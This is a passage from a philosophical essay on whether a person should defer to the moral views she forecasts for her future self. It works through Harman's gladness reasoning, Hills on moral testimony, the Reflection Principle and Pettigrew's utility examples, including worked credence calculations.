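Parfit replies that this argument also applies to other people's values. If it is arrogant for the young man to trust a view because he has it *now*, it is also arrogant to trust it because *he* has it. He should then give equal weight to the values of everyone he believes to be as likely to be right as he is. These people may include his middle-aged self, but also the middle-aged man next door. Parfit does not claim to know whether the sceptical argument succeeds. He thinks the charge of arrogance has force, but he also finds it absurd to say that a person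 must not value more what she values more.

*Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* argues that when two people disagree because their basic moral intuitions conflict, both should suspend judgement. Its reason is that people trust their own intuitions without positive evidence that those intuitions are reliable, so they must extend the same trust to other people's. If this is right, the forecast adds very little, because Mara already knows at 30 that many thoughtful people consider eating meat wrong, and her future self would be only one more.

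But Mara's later self, unlike the neighbours, starts from Mara's present outlook. The forecast is evidence that something can lead her from that outlook to the opposite view of meat. If facts and arguments that she would accept today lead her there, the change matters more to her than a stranger's opinion, because it would reveal a mistake by her own standards. A change caused by new friends or a drug may reveal no such mistake.

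### Being glad afterwards

People appeal to their future approval as well as to their future opinions. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work. This looks like good reasoning, and most people use it often.

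Suppose a 14-year-old girl is considering having a baby. She knows that a baby would make it much harder to get a good education and that she would be a better mother later. But she also knows that if she conceives now, she will love her child and be glad that he exists. She reasons that she should conceive now because she will be glad she did. Nearly everyone would say she should wait, although her reasoning has the same form as Harman's.

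Harman rejects the explanation that love will have distorted the girl's judgement. At 34, the mother may know that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much, yet still not wish away the child she has. Harman considers that preference entirely reasonable, and has already set aside cases of unreasonable gladness, such as when a person takes a drug that will make her happy with terrible choices.

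Another explanation of why the girl's reasoning fails is that it would also support waiting. If she waits and has a son called Tommy in her twenties, she will be glad of that too, because otherwise Tommy would not exist. The two predictions cannot show both that she should conceive now and that she should not. Harman agrees but thinks this is not the main fault. If it were the only one, the girl could conclude that both choices are reasonable, but conceiving at 14 is not.

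The girl also cannot choose whichever option would leave her more glad. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely managing and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the child anyway, she will be intensely glad, because she will find the thought of life without him unbearable. If she decides against it, she will be only mildly glad, as people are when they have been prudent.

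Harman traces the fault to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will reasonably prefer it in the future, and that she will not then be in a worse position to know the facts or judge what is valuable. The principle is modeled on the Reflection Principle, which concerns credences. Harman thinks a principle of this kind might hold for beliefs, because they always aim at the truth and the truth does not change. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change when a person comes to love someone. The mother at 34 has reason to be glad that her child exists, but she did not have that reason at 14, before she had the child.

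Predicted gladness is only sometimes a sign that a choice is right. Harman will be glad that she worked on her paper *because* working on it is the better choice. The sign is misleading if the gladness will come from an attachment that the choice itself creates, or from a person's inability to identify with who she would otherwise have been. Harman applies this to a woman considering joining the army reserves in peacetime. The woman now likes her habit of challenging authority and doesn't mind her laziness. The army would make her tough and respectful, and make her value those traits. Harman concludes that the woman's future gladness is not a good reason to join, though she concedes that this is less obvious than in the other cases.

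Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, extends the discussion to choices made for other people. One example is a circus performer who broke his son's legs so that the boy would walk comically, and whose son was grateful in old age. Howard argues that predicted gladness can help to justify such a choice only if the person choosing also considers how the other person would feel in every other relevant future.

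Mara's love for her friends could mislead her in the same way. Suppose that giving up meat at 30 would lead her to the people she loves most at 50. She would then reasonably be glad that she gave it up, but because of her friends, not out of concern for pigs. If she had kept eating meat and that had led her to someone she loved, she might be equally glad of that.

Being glad of a choice is also different from judging that it was right. The mother at 34 can be glad that she had her son and still advise a girl of 14 to wait. A forecaster who tells Mara that she will think eating meat is wrong gives her more relevant information than one who says she will be glad to have stopped. For an objectivist, how much a pig's suffering matters does not depend on whom Mara loves, so Harman's argument about preferences does not apply to predicted moral beliefs. A subjectivist cannot separate preferences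 from moral beliefs so neatly, because a new attachment may change the attitudes on which he thinks value depends.

### Taking a verdict on trust

Suppose Mara has excellent grounds to think her judgement at 50 will be correct. Many philosophers would still find something wrong with her adopting it at 30 merely because she will hold it. *A plea for moral deference* lists words they have used to describe moral deference, including "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

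In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) gives an example similar to Mara's. Someone who wonders whether she may eat meat can ask a friend whether animals suffer and take the friend's word for it. She can also ask for moral advice and think it over. But it seems odd for her to ask whether eating meat is permissible, then accept the answer and act on it without hearing any reasons. Hills calls a moral claim given without reasons *pure moral testimony*, and the forecaster has given Mara only this.

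Hills accepts that a person can gain moral knowledge in this way. But the person does not gain moral understanding, which Hills describes as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, identify the reasons when given the conclusion, and do the same in similar cases. Mara would lack these abilities if she relied on the forecast alone. She would know that she should refuse bacon, but she would have to ask the forecaster again about eggs.

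Hills thinks understanding matters partly because of its connection with *morally worthy* action, which is doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and only the dutiful one acts worthily. Hills adds a third, who does so because someone told him it is right. He may mean well, but he is not responding to whatever makes it right. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* reports that Hills and Sarah McGrath both argued in 2009 that moral deference is incompatible with morally worthy action.

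The philosopher Julia Markovits disagrees. She argues that a patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it seems to have done the right thing for a good reason, although only the doctor knows how the medicine works. Hills replies that the doctor still has expertise that the patient lacks, and that we should similarly distinguish a person who sees why an act is right from someone who relies on that person's word. This seems right, but the conclusion is modest, since it allows that the patient should take the medicine.

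In *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), Richard Chappell grants that testimony gives people knowledge at best, and that understanding is valuable in ways that mere knowledge is not. It follows that relying on testimony is often less than ideal, but not that it is bad, or that people would understand more if they ignored testimony.

David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*. He argues that, other things being equal, people have a moral duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, so deferring to a moral expert who is more likely to be right is sometimes admirable and even obligatory. Enoch agrees that deference is fishy and tries to explain why, but he denies that this makes it wrong. His argument is persuasive when a mistake would harm other people or animals. If Mara has good reason to trust the verdict but keeps eating pork for the twenty years she spends working out the reasons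 for herself, pigs will be harmed in the meantime.

Hills accepts that some people should defer. She compares them to someone who cannot stop after one glass of wine and so should not imitate a temperate person who can. She also discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it unless it is blatant. Jones thinks he should have believed women he knew when they called certain men sexist, even when he could not see why. Hills and Enoch therefore disagree mainly about how often ordinary adults resemble Peter. Mara at 30 might resemble him if she cares about cruelty but has never learned to notice it in the treatment of the animals she eats.

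Others doubt that the oddness needs a special explanation. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa discusses Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat, has recently realised that eating it raises moral issues, and takes a verdict on trust instead of thinking further. According to Hills, Sliwa thinks such cases look bad for reasons that have little to do with deference. The person may be avoiding responsibility or ignorant of something every adult should know. On a controversial subject such as meat, it may be unreasonable to expect any adviser to be reliable. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers the related explanation that moral deference arouses suspicion in the same way as deference to an *epistemic peer*, someone no better placed to judge than oneself.

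Both explanations fit Mara. Twenty more years do not make her later self an expert on meat, and if her present and later selves are equally good judges, she has no more reason to adopt the later view than to keep her own. But neither explanation applies if we suppose that the later self is more reliable, as Enoch's argument requires.

The debate also bears on what moral judgements are. McGrath has argued that moral deference is a puzzle for realists, because if moral facts resemble other facts, people should be able to learn them from someone who knows them. Hills notes that simpler rivals to realism can answer easily, because if a moral judgement only expresses the speaker's attitude, nobody has any obvious reason to adopt it on trust. Quasi-realists cannot use this answer so easily, because they also want to speak of moral knowledge and so must explain why one person cannot simply pass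 it on to another.

### When the adviser is oneself

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map app gives directions. Most of us would readily follow the map but hesitate to let the moral app decide whether we may eat a steak. Howell points out that we would hesitate even if the advice came from ourselves. A man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should probably believe it again. But if he has also forgotten his values and discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong, it seems much more doubtful that he should adopt that view because he once held it. Howell thinks the same applies when a person learns what moral judgement she will make in the future.

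Howell uses these cases to argue that moral deference is a problem even when there is no reason to doubt the adviser's honesty or competence. He says that people have little reason to fear manipulation by their past or future selves, and that any reason to doubt the other self's competence would also be a reason to doubt one's own. He is right about dishonesty, but his claim about competence is too strong for a gap of twenty years. A drug could ruin Mara's judgement at 50 without casting any doubt on it at 30. Still, Howell could accept this and say that deference would seem odd even if Mara had no particular doubts about her later self.

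His own explanation, as Hills summarises it, is that virtue requires a person's beliefs, feelings and motives to fit together. If Mara adopts the verdict at 30, she may believe that eating meat is wrong while the smell of bacon still makes her think only of breakfast. Hills replies that deference can be a first step and that the feelings may follow. This reply is unusually strong in Mara's case, because the forecaster has told her that she will come to hold the view for herself.

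But that advantage brings a danger that other advisers do not pose. Suppose Mara gives up meat at 30 because she is told that at 50 she will think eating it wrong, and at 50 she thinks so only because she has believed it for twenty years. The forecast has come true, but she has never had a reason that bears on whether eating meat is wrong. A friend's opinion does not usually depend on whether Mara defers to it. So before giving the forecast any weight, she should ask what she would have thought at 50 if she had never heard it.

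She also needs to know what kind of deference she would be engaging in. Howell distinguishes three kinds. *Empirical* deference relies on someone else's knowledge of non-moral facts, and he finds nothing generally wrong with it. In *derivative* deference, the adviser works out what follows from values that the person already has, as a priest might when a parishioner is torn between honesty and respect for her parents. This troubles Howell somewhat, and more so if the person does not know which of her values the adviser has used. *Foundational* deference, in which a person takes on a value that she did not have before, troubles him most. Mara's four histories fall under different kinds:

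| How her later self reaches her view | Kind of deference | What Mara at 30 would be trusting |
|---|---|---|
| She learns new facts | Empirical | Her later knowledge of how farm animals live |
| She follows an argument | Derivative | Her later skill in applying her present concern about cruelty |
| She changes her company | Foundational, if her friends give her a new value | A value that she does not yet have |
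| She takes a drug | Foundational, if the drug gives her a new value | A value that she does not yet have |

Since the forecaster has reported only the verdict, Mara cannot tell which row describes her case. Trusting her later self may be as harmless as believing a good book about farms, or it may mean adopting values that a prescribed drug gave her.

She could respond by changing what she does but not what she believes. Howell separates deference in action from deference in belief. He might wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming any opinion about whether it suits him. Mara could likewise stop eating meat as a precaution while still thinking it is probably permissible. But if a vegetarian Mara learned that she would later think eating meat permissible, she would have no matching reason to start, because abstaining is permissible on both views. The precaution would instead favor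 eating meat if one of her two selves thought she had a duty to eat it, for instance because her health depended on it and her children depended on her.

Mara could also treat the forecast as a reason to investigate for herself. On Howell's definition, a person defers only if someone else's belief *sustains* her own. If the forecast prompts Mara to visit a farm, and what she sees there convinces her, she has not deferred to anybody. If she searches carefully and finds nothing that convinces her, that is some evidence that her friends or a drug will cause the change. But the evidence is weak if moral understanding depends partly on first-hand experience, as *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* maintains. Her later self may have kept pigs for ten years and learned things from them that Mara could not learn by searching at 30.

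## Deference to a future self as a rule of probability

Whether Mara should give the forecast any weight at 30 depends largely on how good a judge she expects to be at 50. If moral views are beliefs about an objective standard, this is a problem in probability theory, much like deciding how far to trust a second doctor. Mara can use probability theory to work out how confident she should be that eating meat is wrong, given how much she trusts her later self's judgment, though she cannot use it to find out whether eating meat is in fact wrong.

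### Values as estimates

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, sets out this approach in detail before rejecting it. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how good it is. The objectivist Pettigrew has in mind (he mentions Ralph Wedgwood as someone who holds a similar view) believes that one such function is the true one and that people are unsure which. How much someone values an outcome is then her estimate of its true value. To calculate it, she multiplies the value that each candidate function gives the outcome by her credence that this function is the true one, and adds up the results:

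U(outcome) = Σ P(OU is the true function) × OU(outcome)

Here P is her credence, OU stands for each candidate function in turn, and U is her own utility for the outcome.

Suppose that at 30, Mara has a credence of 0.3 that eating meat is wrong. Suppose also that a ham sandwich is worth −3 if eating meat is wrong and 2 if it isn't, and that a plate of beans is worth 0 either way. Her utility for the ham is 0.3 × (−3) + 0.7 × 2 = 0.5, so she orders the ham. If her credence were 0.9, her utility for the ham would be 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 2 = −2.5, and she would order the beans. Her values would have changed only because her opinion about what is valuable had changed.

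People sometimes talk about their values in this way. Pettigrew notes that many new parents say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. But the formula cannot account for Parfit's would-be poet, who stopped caring about poetry without deciding that it was any less worthwhile. If his utilities were only estimates of objective value, they could not have changed. An objectivist could reply that something else changed, such as what held his attention, but she would then have to explain why that should affect what he does. The approach suits Mara's view of meat better, because at 50 she thinks she has found something out.

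It also suggests an easy answer to the hard question of whether a person should choose by her past, present or future values. Philosophers argue about this, but as Pettigrew observes, nobody has a similar argument about credences. When deciding whether to take an umbrella, a person uses her present credence that it will rain, which she has already adjusted to fit whatever she knows about her past and future opinions. If values are a kind of belief, perhaps she can do the same with them.

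### The Reflection Principle

In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for this adjustment, the Reflection Principle. Under this principle, a person's present credence in something should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she is certain that tomorrow she will be 70% confident of rain on Saturday, she should be 70% confident now. If she thinks she is equally likely to be 60% or 70% confident tomorrow, she should be 65% confident now.

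The rule's appeal is easiest to see when someone breaks it. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, imagines a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the six o'clock news and updates his forecast overnight for the morning bulletin. Someone reads his manual of procedures and finds that, whatever data come in during the night, the morning figure will be below 20%. Something is clearly wrong with the evening forecast. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's opinion should at least lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may later hold.

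Van Fraassen had earlier defended Reflection with an argument about bets, which he illustrates with a boy called Pierino. Pierino values one block as much as three marbles, but he knows that in a year he will value one marble as much as three blocks. He is therefore willing to sell three marbles for one block now and buy them back next year for nine blocks. He ends up with the same number of marbles and eight fewer blocks. A person who violates the Reflection Principle can suffer similar losses if she bets according to her credences. By 1995, van Fraassen no longer considered such arguments a good basis for the discussion, though he still found them useful for discovering principles. That seems wise in Pierino's case, since a child who expects to value blocks less in the future has not obviously made a mistake.

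### Effie and the army

Pettigrew uses the example of Effie to show what Reflection would achieve. Effie is 20 and deciding whether to become a soldier. She is indifferent now, but she knows that by 30 she will value an army career either very highly or hardly at all, and she thinks the two equally likely. Enlisting will not affect which of the two happens.

There are two candidates for the true utility function. The first assigns being a soldier a value of 9, the second assigns it 1, and both assign civilian life 5. (Averaging them makes sense only if they measure value on the same scale.) At 20, Effie has a credence of 0.5 in each. Her credence in the first will rise to 0.9 if she comes to admire soldiering and fall to 0.1 if she comes to disapprove of it.

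| | Credence that soldiering is worth 9 | Her utility for enlisting | Her utility for staying a civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effie at 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, if she admires soldiering | 0.9 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, if she disapproves of it | 0.1 | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 | 5 |

Effie obeys the Reflection Principle, because the average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5. The average of her later utilities for enlisting is 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 5, which is also her utility for it now. So it makes no difference whether she evaluates enlisting by her present values or by the average of her possible future ones. (Pettigrew's draft gives 1.8 and 8.2 as her later utilities for staying a civilian. On his own figures both should be 5, but his conclusion stands, because 1.8 and 8.2 also average 5.)

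He proves that the two evaluations always agree if a person obeys Reflection and treats the state of the world as independent of which utility function is true. Effie meets the independence condition if learning that soldiering is worth 9 would not change how likely she thinks she is to become a soldier once she has enlisted.

The result concerns how good each option looks, and Effie may still do better to wait than to toss a coin today. Suppose the army would still take her at 30 and she would lose nothing by the delay. She could then wait and enlist only if she had come to admire soldiering. By her present estimate, this plan is worth 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.6, which is better than either choice now, provided her later opinion is evidence of what soldiering is really worth. If some accident of her twenties will decide her opinion, she gains nothing by waiting.

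### Drugs, forgetting and Fernando's pension

Pettigrew imagines that he has just eaten magic mushrooms. He knows from experience that in ten minutes he will be almost certain that he is floating in outer space. If he followed the Reflection Principle, he would have to be almost certain of it now.

People can have good reason to break the rule even if they haven't taken a drug. Briggs (2009) lists several kinds of counterexample in *Distorted Reflection*, including one about memory from William Talbott. You are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget this dinner. You will remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten, so your credence that you had it tonight will be 0.1. It would be absurd to lower your credence to 0.1 now, with the plate in front of you. Similarly, if Mara had worked on a pig farm at 20, she might know more about pigs at 30 than at 50.

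In these cases the later self will be worse informed or will respond badly to what she knows. Pettigrew thinks we naturally say the same about Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension to effective charities when he retires. If he accepts, he cannot change his mind. He wants to accept now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. On the objectivist's account, he expects to become confident that giving to them is objectively better. He does not expect to learn anything that would justify that confidence, and he regards the change as irrational.

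Pettigrew therefore considers a *Weak Reflection Principle*, which applies only if a person knows that her later credences will be rational and that she will reach them from her present ones by a rational process. It does not apply to the mushroom case or to Fernando, who can ignore his later opinion and accept the offer.

But Fernando should be careful about calling the shift irrational, since he may do so only because he dislikes the result. Perhaps retired people understand better what their children need. He cannot use the Weak Reflection Principle to decide whether the shift is rational, because a person must decide whether a change is rational before applying the principle.

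Briggs uses such cases to reply to the argument about bets. Some people who would accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss have incoherent credences, but others merely doubt themselves. A person who expects a drug to distort her beliefs is in the second group, and she may have good reason to doubt herself. *Diachronic Dutch Books* objects that Briggs's test for telling the two groups apart wrongly classifies some cases of self-doubt as incoherence.

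### Franklin and two reasonable views

Fernando's partner, Franklin, can give 10% of his pension to health charities, give it to educational charities, or keep it all. He now prefers health to education, and prefers either to keeping the money. He has watched relatives and friends shift their priorities from health to education as they aged, and he knows he will do the same. Unlike Fernando, he thinks that both rankings are reasonable and that his change from one to the other will be rational.

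Franklin meets the conditions of the Weak Reflection Principle, so the principle requires him to rank education first today. Pettigrew thinks this is wrong, because Franklin's later view will only be a different reasonable view, no better informed than his present one.

He supports this with an example that doesn't involve values. Suppose the evidence about a possible stock market crash justifies any credence between 0.44 and 0.47. An analyst starts at 0.45 and, without learning anything new, drifts up to 0.46 over two hours. She seems rational throughout, even if she knew from the start that this would happen. But under the Weak Reflection Principle, she would be irrational for not starting at 0.46.

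A defender of the principle can deny that the evidence ever leaves such latitude by appealing to the *uniqueness thesis*, which holds that there is exactly one rational response to any body of evidence. If that is true, the analyst was irrational either at 0.45 or at 0.46, and Franklin's two rankings cannot both be rational unless he learns something in between. Pettigrew's counterexamples therefore depend on *permissivism*, the view that the same evidence can justify more than one response. Permissivism is plausible about whether health matters more than education, where it is hard even to say what the evidence is. But if it is true there, Franklin could just as reasonably have held the opposite view, and he may wonder why he should act on the one he happens to have.

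### Learning more and reasoning differently

Pettigrew explains the counterexamples by dividing Reflection into two claims. The first, a theorem of probability, is that a person's current credence must equal the average of the credences she would have if she learned what her later credence will be. The second is that if she learned her later credence, she should adopt it. The counterexamples affect only the second claim.

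Briggs shows when the further claim holds. To *conditionalise* on new evidence is to adopt the credence one already had on the supposition that the evidence was true. Suppose Mara plans to visit a farm and thinks there is a one in four chance that she will find terrible suffering. If she does, her credence that eating meat is wrong should be 0.9, and if she doesn't, it should be 0.1. These figures fit her present credence of 0.3, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. Now a forecaster tells her only that her credence after the visit will be 0.9. She can infer that she will find terrible suffering, so she should move to 0.9 before she goes. She should do so because the forecast has in effect given her the evidence early, not because her later self has authority over her.

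Briggs proves that a person should obey Reflection if she is certain that she will conditionalise and that whatever she takes as evidence will be true. The proof also assumes that she knows her own credences, that the things she might learn are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, and that she is certain conditionalising is the right way to learn.

Hardly anyone can be so certain about herself, so Briggs gives a more general rule. A person who learns her later credence should correct it by the amount she expects it to be too high or too low, given the evidence she will then have. In an example from Patrick Maher, you are 90% sure that a magician called Persi knows how a coin landed, but he is so persuasive that if he tells you it landed heads, you will be certain of it. In the other 10% of cases he is guessing, and half of his guesses are right. So if you learn that you will be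 certain of heads, you should correct that later credence by 0.05, which makes your credence now 0.95.

Briggs reports that other philosophers have put similar conditions on deference. Ned Hall holds that a person should treat her later self as an expert if she expects to receive true evidence and respond to it rationally. Adam Elga holds that, to defer, she must trust both her later memory and her later judgement. If Mara at 50 will know more about farms but reason as she does now, she can defer to her later self as she would to an honest witness. If she will have the same evidence but reason differently, she needs grounds for thinking the new way of reasoning is more reliable.

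The history in which Mara follows an argument falls between the two. The comparison of dogs and pigs gives her no new evidence about animals. The theory Briggs uses describes an ideal reasoner who already sees everything that follows from her beliefs, so such an argument could never surprise her. The proof therefore does not cover Mara's case, though it seems fair to treat noticing a consequence as a kind of learning and to extend the rule to it.

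Briggs also describes an agnostic who is considering a doctorate at William James University, where all the professors think that people may choose what to believe. She expects she would come out a believer. If she thinks the university will ruin her standards, she should ignore the prediction. If she thinks it will make her sensitive to evidence she now overlooks, she should become more confident today that God exists. If she thinks it will do some of each, she should raise her confidence by a smaller amount. Mara's vegetarian friends could affect her in the same three ways.

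### The Reasoning Room

When two people reason differently from the same evidence, the right response to learning the other's opinion can be surprising. Michael Titelbaum and Matt Kopec devised a case of this kind, the Reasoning Room, which Pettigrew adapts to future selves.

Ten people in a room share the same evidence, but each has her own method of reasoning about it. They consider a long series of hypotheses. Each time, nine of them agree, one dissents, and the nine are right. Nobody can predict who will dissent next, but in the long run each person dissents 10% of the time, so each is right 90% of the time. You consider a new hypothesis and conclude that it is true, so your credence is 90%. Then you pick one of the others at random, and she tells you that her credence is 10%.

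Your credence should fall to 50%. Take 100 hypotheses that you judge to be true:

- 90 of them are true. You are in the majority each time, and one of the other nine people dissents. Picking at random, you will find the dissenter in about 10 of these cases.
- 10 of them are false. You are the dissenter, so whoever you pick will disagree with you in all 10.

The person you pick will therefore disagree with you in about 20 cases, and you are right in 10 of those. If the person agrees with you, you cannot be the dissenter, so your credence should rise to 100%.

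Stewart Cohen has argued that someone who already knows which opinions are rational should not change their own opinion on meeting a person who holds one of them. You knew in advance that somebody in the room might rationally have a credence of 10%. Pettigrew replies with the example of an urn. You are 90% sure that it contains nine red balls and one blue, and 10% sure that it contains nine blue and one red. You know that there is a blue ball in it either way, but if the first ball you draw is blue, you should still lower your confidence that most are red, again to 50%.

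Suppose that the other nine people are nine of your future selves, and you learn the credence of one of them, chosen at random. If it is 10%, you should move to 50%, and if it is 90%, you should move to 100%. You should not adopt the later credence in either case, even though all nine selves are rational. Your response should depend on how reliably you think the later opinion indicates the truth.

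Mara cannot apply these figures to her own case. In the room, agreement is strong evidence because no two people are ever wrong together. Mara's errors at 50 will probably resemble her errors at 30, since both selves grew up with the same parents and may have the same blind spots. If she hears that she will still approve of eating meat at 50, she should therefore become only a little more confident, if at all. The people in the room also have a record of which hypotheses turned out to be true. Nobody has such a record for moral judgements, so Mara has to estimate her later self's reliability from general considerations, such as whether she is likely to learn more or to forget.

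The same reasoning explains why Pettigrew's objectivist should act on her *present* credences once she has taken the forecast into account. People with different credences are all trying to get at the truth. If someone deciding for a group has weighed the others' opinions as evidence, they cannot complain that she treated them unfairly by using her own final estimate. Similarly, Franklin should first decide how much evidence his later opinion gives him about the value of health and education. He may keep his present ranking, adopt the later one or settle somewhere between them. He should then give his money accordingly, and his later self will have no complaint.

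### From 0.3 to 0.66

Suppose that Mara's credence that eating meat is wrong is 0.3, and that a completely reliable forecaster tells her it will be 0.9 when she is 50. With the forecast in mind, she thinks it 60% likely that the change will come from learning. She thinks it 40% likely that it will come from drift, meaning influences that have no bearing on whether eating meat is wrong. If the change comes from learning, she should already be at 0.9. If it comes from drift, she should ignore it and stay at 0.3. Since she doesn't know which it will be, her credence should be:

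0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

Briggs's correction gives the same answer, 0.66. Mara expects her later credence to be too high by 0.6 if the change is drift, and there is a 40% chance of that, so she subtracts 0.24 from 0.9.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- She is asking the same question at both ages. If drift gave her a new meaning for "wrong", the 0.9 would be an answer to something else.
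- If she learns, she takes in only truths, forgets nothing relevant and responds to what she learns as she should.
- If she drifts, neither the forecast nor the fact that she will drift is evidence about meat. This would be false if her new friends were unusually good judges of moral questions.
- The change comes entirely from learning or entirely from drift. If facts would take her to 0.6 and her friends would carry her from there to 0.9, she should move to 0.6.
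- Hearing the forecast does not itself cause the change.
- The 60% and 40% are her credences after she has heard the forecast.

The last of these is easy to get wrong. Suppose that before the forecast she thought learning and drift equally likely to determine her later view. If learning would take her to 0.9 in one case out of four, and drift in one out of six, then the forecast makes learning 60% likely. But suppose she already had many vegetarian friends, so that drift would take her to 0.9 in three cases out of four. The forecast would then make learning only 25% likely, and she should move to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. She should give the forecast less weight if she would probably have come to hold the view whatever the truth about meat.

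The rule also applies to the reverse change. Suppose Mara is a vegetarian whose credence that eating meat is wrong is 0.7, and she learns that it will fall to 0.1. The same weights of 60% and 40% give her a new credence of 0.34, so she would be 66% confident that eating meat is permissible.

Raising her credence to 0.66 lowers her utility for the ham from 0.5 to −1.3 on the earlier figures, so she should now order the beans. She should prefer the beans whenever her credence is above 0.4. Her credence would reach 0.4 if she thought there was only a one in six chance that the change would come from learning, so she can have good reason to act on a forecast she mostly distrusts.

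The calculation avoids a weakness in Parfit's treatment of growing wiser, which left open how much a person should trust her later self. But the 60% still needs a basis, and a careless guess will make the answer look more precise than it is.

### Whether there is one true utility function

Pettigrew rejects the objectivist approach because it requires too many facts about value. He accepts that there are some. Most people agree, for example, that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratch on his finger. But a single true utility function would also require facts about whether, and by how much, conformity is better than self-direction, a life among books is better than one spent in nature, and studying physics is better than playing in a band. Pettigrew finds this extremely implausible.

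An objectivist could reply that he mistakes ignorance for the absence of a fact. Socrates had a definite number of hairs, though nobody can say how many, and there could likewise be a fact about whether health or education matters more. The comparison is weak because we know what it would be to count the hairs, but we have no such idea of what would make physics exactly 1.3 times as valuable as music.

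A more cautious objectivist could hold that several utility functions are equally correct, and that they match on some matters, such as the badness of torture, but differ on others. Pettigrew allows for this more liberal objectivism, if a person no longer has to represent her values with a single function. It would be enough for much of the reasoning about Mara. Her move from 0.3 to 0.66 requires only that there be a fact about whether eating meat is wrong, and she can believe that without believing that there is a best career. To decide what to have for lunch, she also needs some idea of how bad eating meat would be, but a rough one will usually do. However, if the correct functions differ about meat, she has nothing definite to be 66% confident of.

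The objectivist could instead keep one true function and make it sensitive to people's tastes. It might be objectively good for people to do work they love, so that physics is better for someone who loves physics and music is better for someone who loves music. Pettigrew's examples would then be less of a problem for the objectivist, since no career would have to be best for everyone. But a woman who moves from music to physics might then be right at both ages, because her tastes have changed and her beliefs about value have not. Reflection does not help her decide at 20 whether to spend her savings on a piano that she will love for ten years and then ignore, because her later self would be less interested in the piano but no better informed about it. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, proposes that in such cases a person should choose by a weighted average of her different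 selves' utilities.

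## Choosing when neither self is mistaken

A forecast that a woman will tire of a piano may still matter when she decides whether to buy it, because her later self will have less money and a piano she no longer enjoys.

On the objectivist view, Franklin could decide by his own credences once he had weighed his later opinion as evidence, because all his selves want the truth about which charities matter more. Pettigrew thinks a subjectivist cannot decide this way, because a person's selves share no such aim in what they value. Suppose someone is booking a holiday for a group of friends. Some prefer mountains and others beaches, and neither preference is a mistake. If she books the mountains only because she likes them, the others have a complaint, even if she listened to them carefully. Similarly, if Franklin gives part of his pension to health charities only because he prefers them now, his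 later self can complain that his own values were given no weight.

A person can arguably be unfair to herself, because her later self, like an absent friend, will bear the consequences of the decision but cannot take part in it. Past selves are a harder case, because nothing can now go well or badly for them. Pettigrew suggests that a person may still owe them something if she benefits from sacrifices they made.

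### Aneri's two offers

Aneri can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer for her local council. She now values conformity slightly more than self-direction. Police work would leave her much less room to direct herself than the conservation job, which does leave some. With her present values, she would find police work frustrating. But she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. Pettigrew cites research by Anat Bardi and colleagues which suggests that police training changes recruits' values, and does not just attract people who already had them. If Aneri joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity much more.

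Pettigrew gives her these utilities, on a single scale:

| | Aneri up to now | Aneri later, if she takes the job |
|---|---|---|
| Police career | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation career | 6 | 6 |

He assumes that both sets of values are reasonable. At least three rules could settle her choice.

### Satisfying what she values at each moment

Aneri could add up how well each moment of her life would satisfy the values she has at that moment. Suppose the figures in the table also measure how well a year in each job satisfies her, and that her values change after two years of a 30-year career. The police would give her 2 × 2 + 28 × 18 = 508 and conservation 30 × 6 = 180, so she should join the police.

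The rule works well for pleasures. Pettigrew likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays, so if a friend offers on Monday to bring him one of them on Friday, he should ask for the chocolate. He values the pleasure of eating on both days, and only its source changes. His brother once judged by his current tastes instead, refusing to learn to like broccoli because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it.

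It is harder to name anything Aneri values throughout, except getting whatever she approves of at the time. This also makes it too easy for her to give up her values. If her later utility for police work were only 7, police work would still score higher, by 200 to 180, and she would be giving up her present values for a slightly better fit between her values and her job. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if one were so ready to stop valuing it.

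The rule also fails to account for the value of long projects. Pettigrew imagines Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but sees little value in half-written ones. She expects to lose interest in the achievement as soon as she finishes. She will never have the finished novel and value it at the same time, so under the rule the book is worthless to her. Yet it seems sensible for her to write it.

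### Following her higher-order preferences

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called choices like Aneri's *big decisions*, because they are likely to change the chooser's values. According to Pettigrew, she favoured something close to deciding by higher-order preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. This suits Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters. He values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, so he should spend more time with her.

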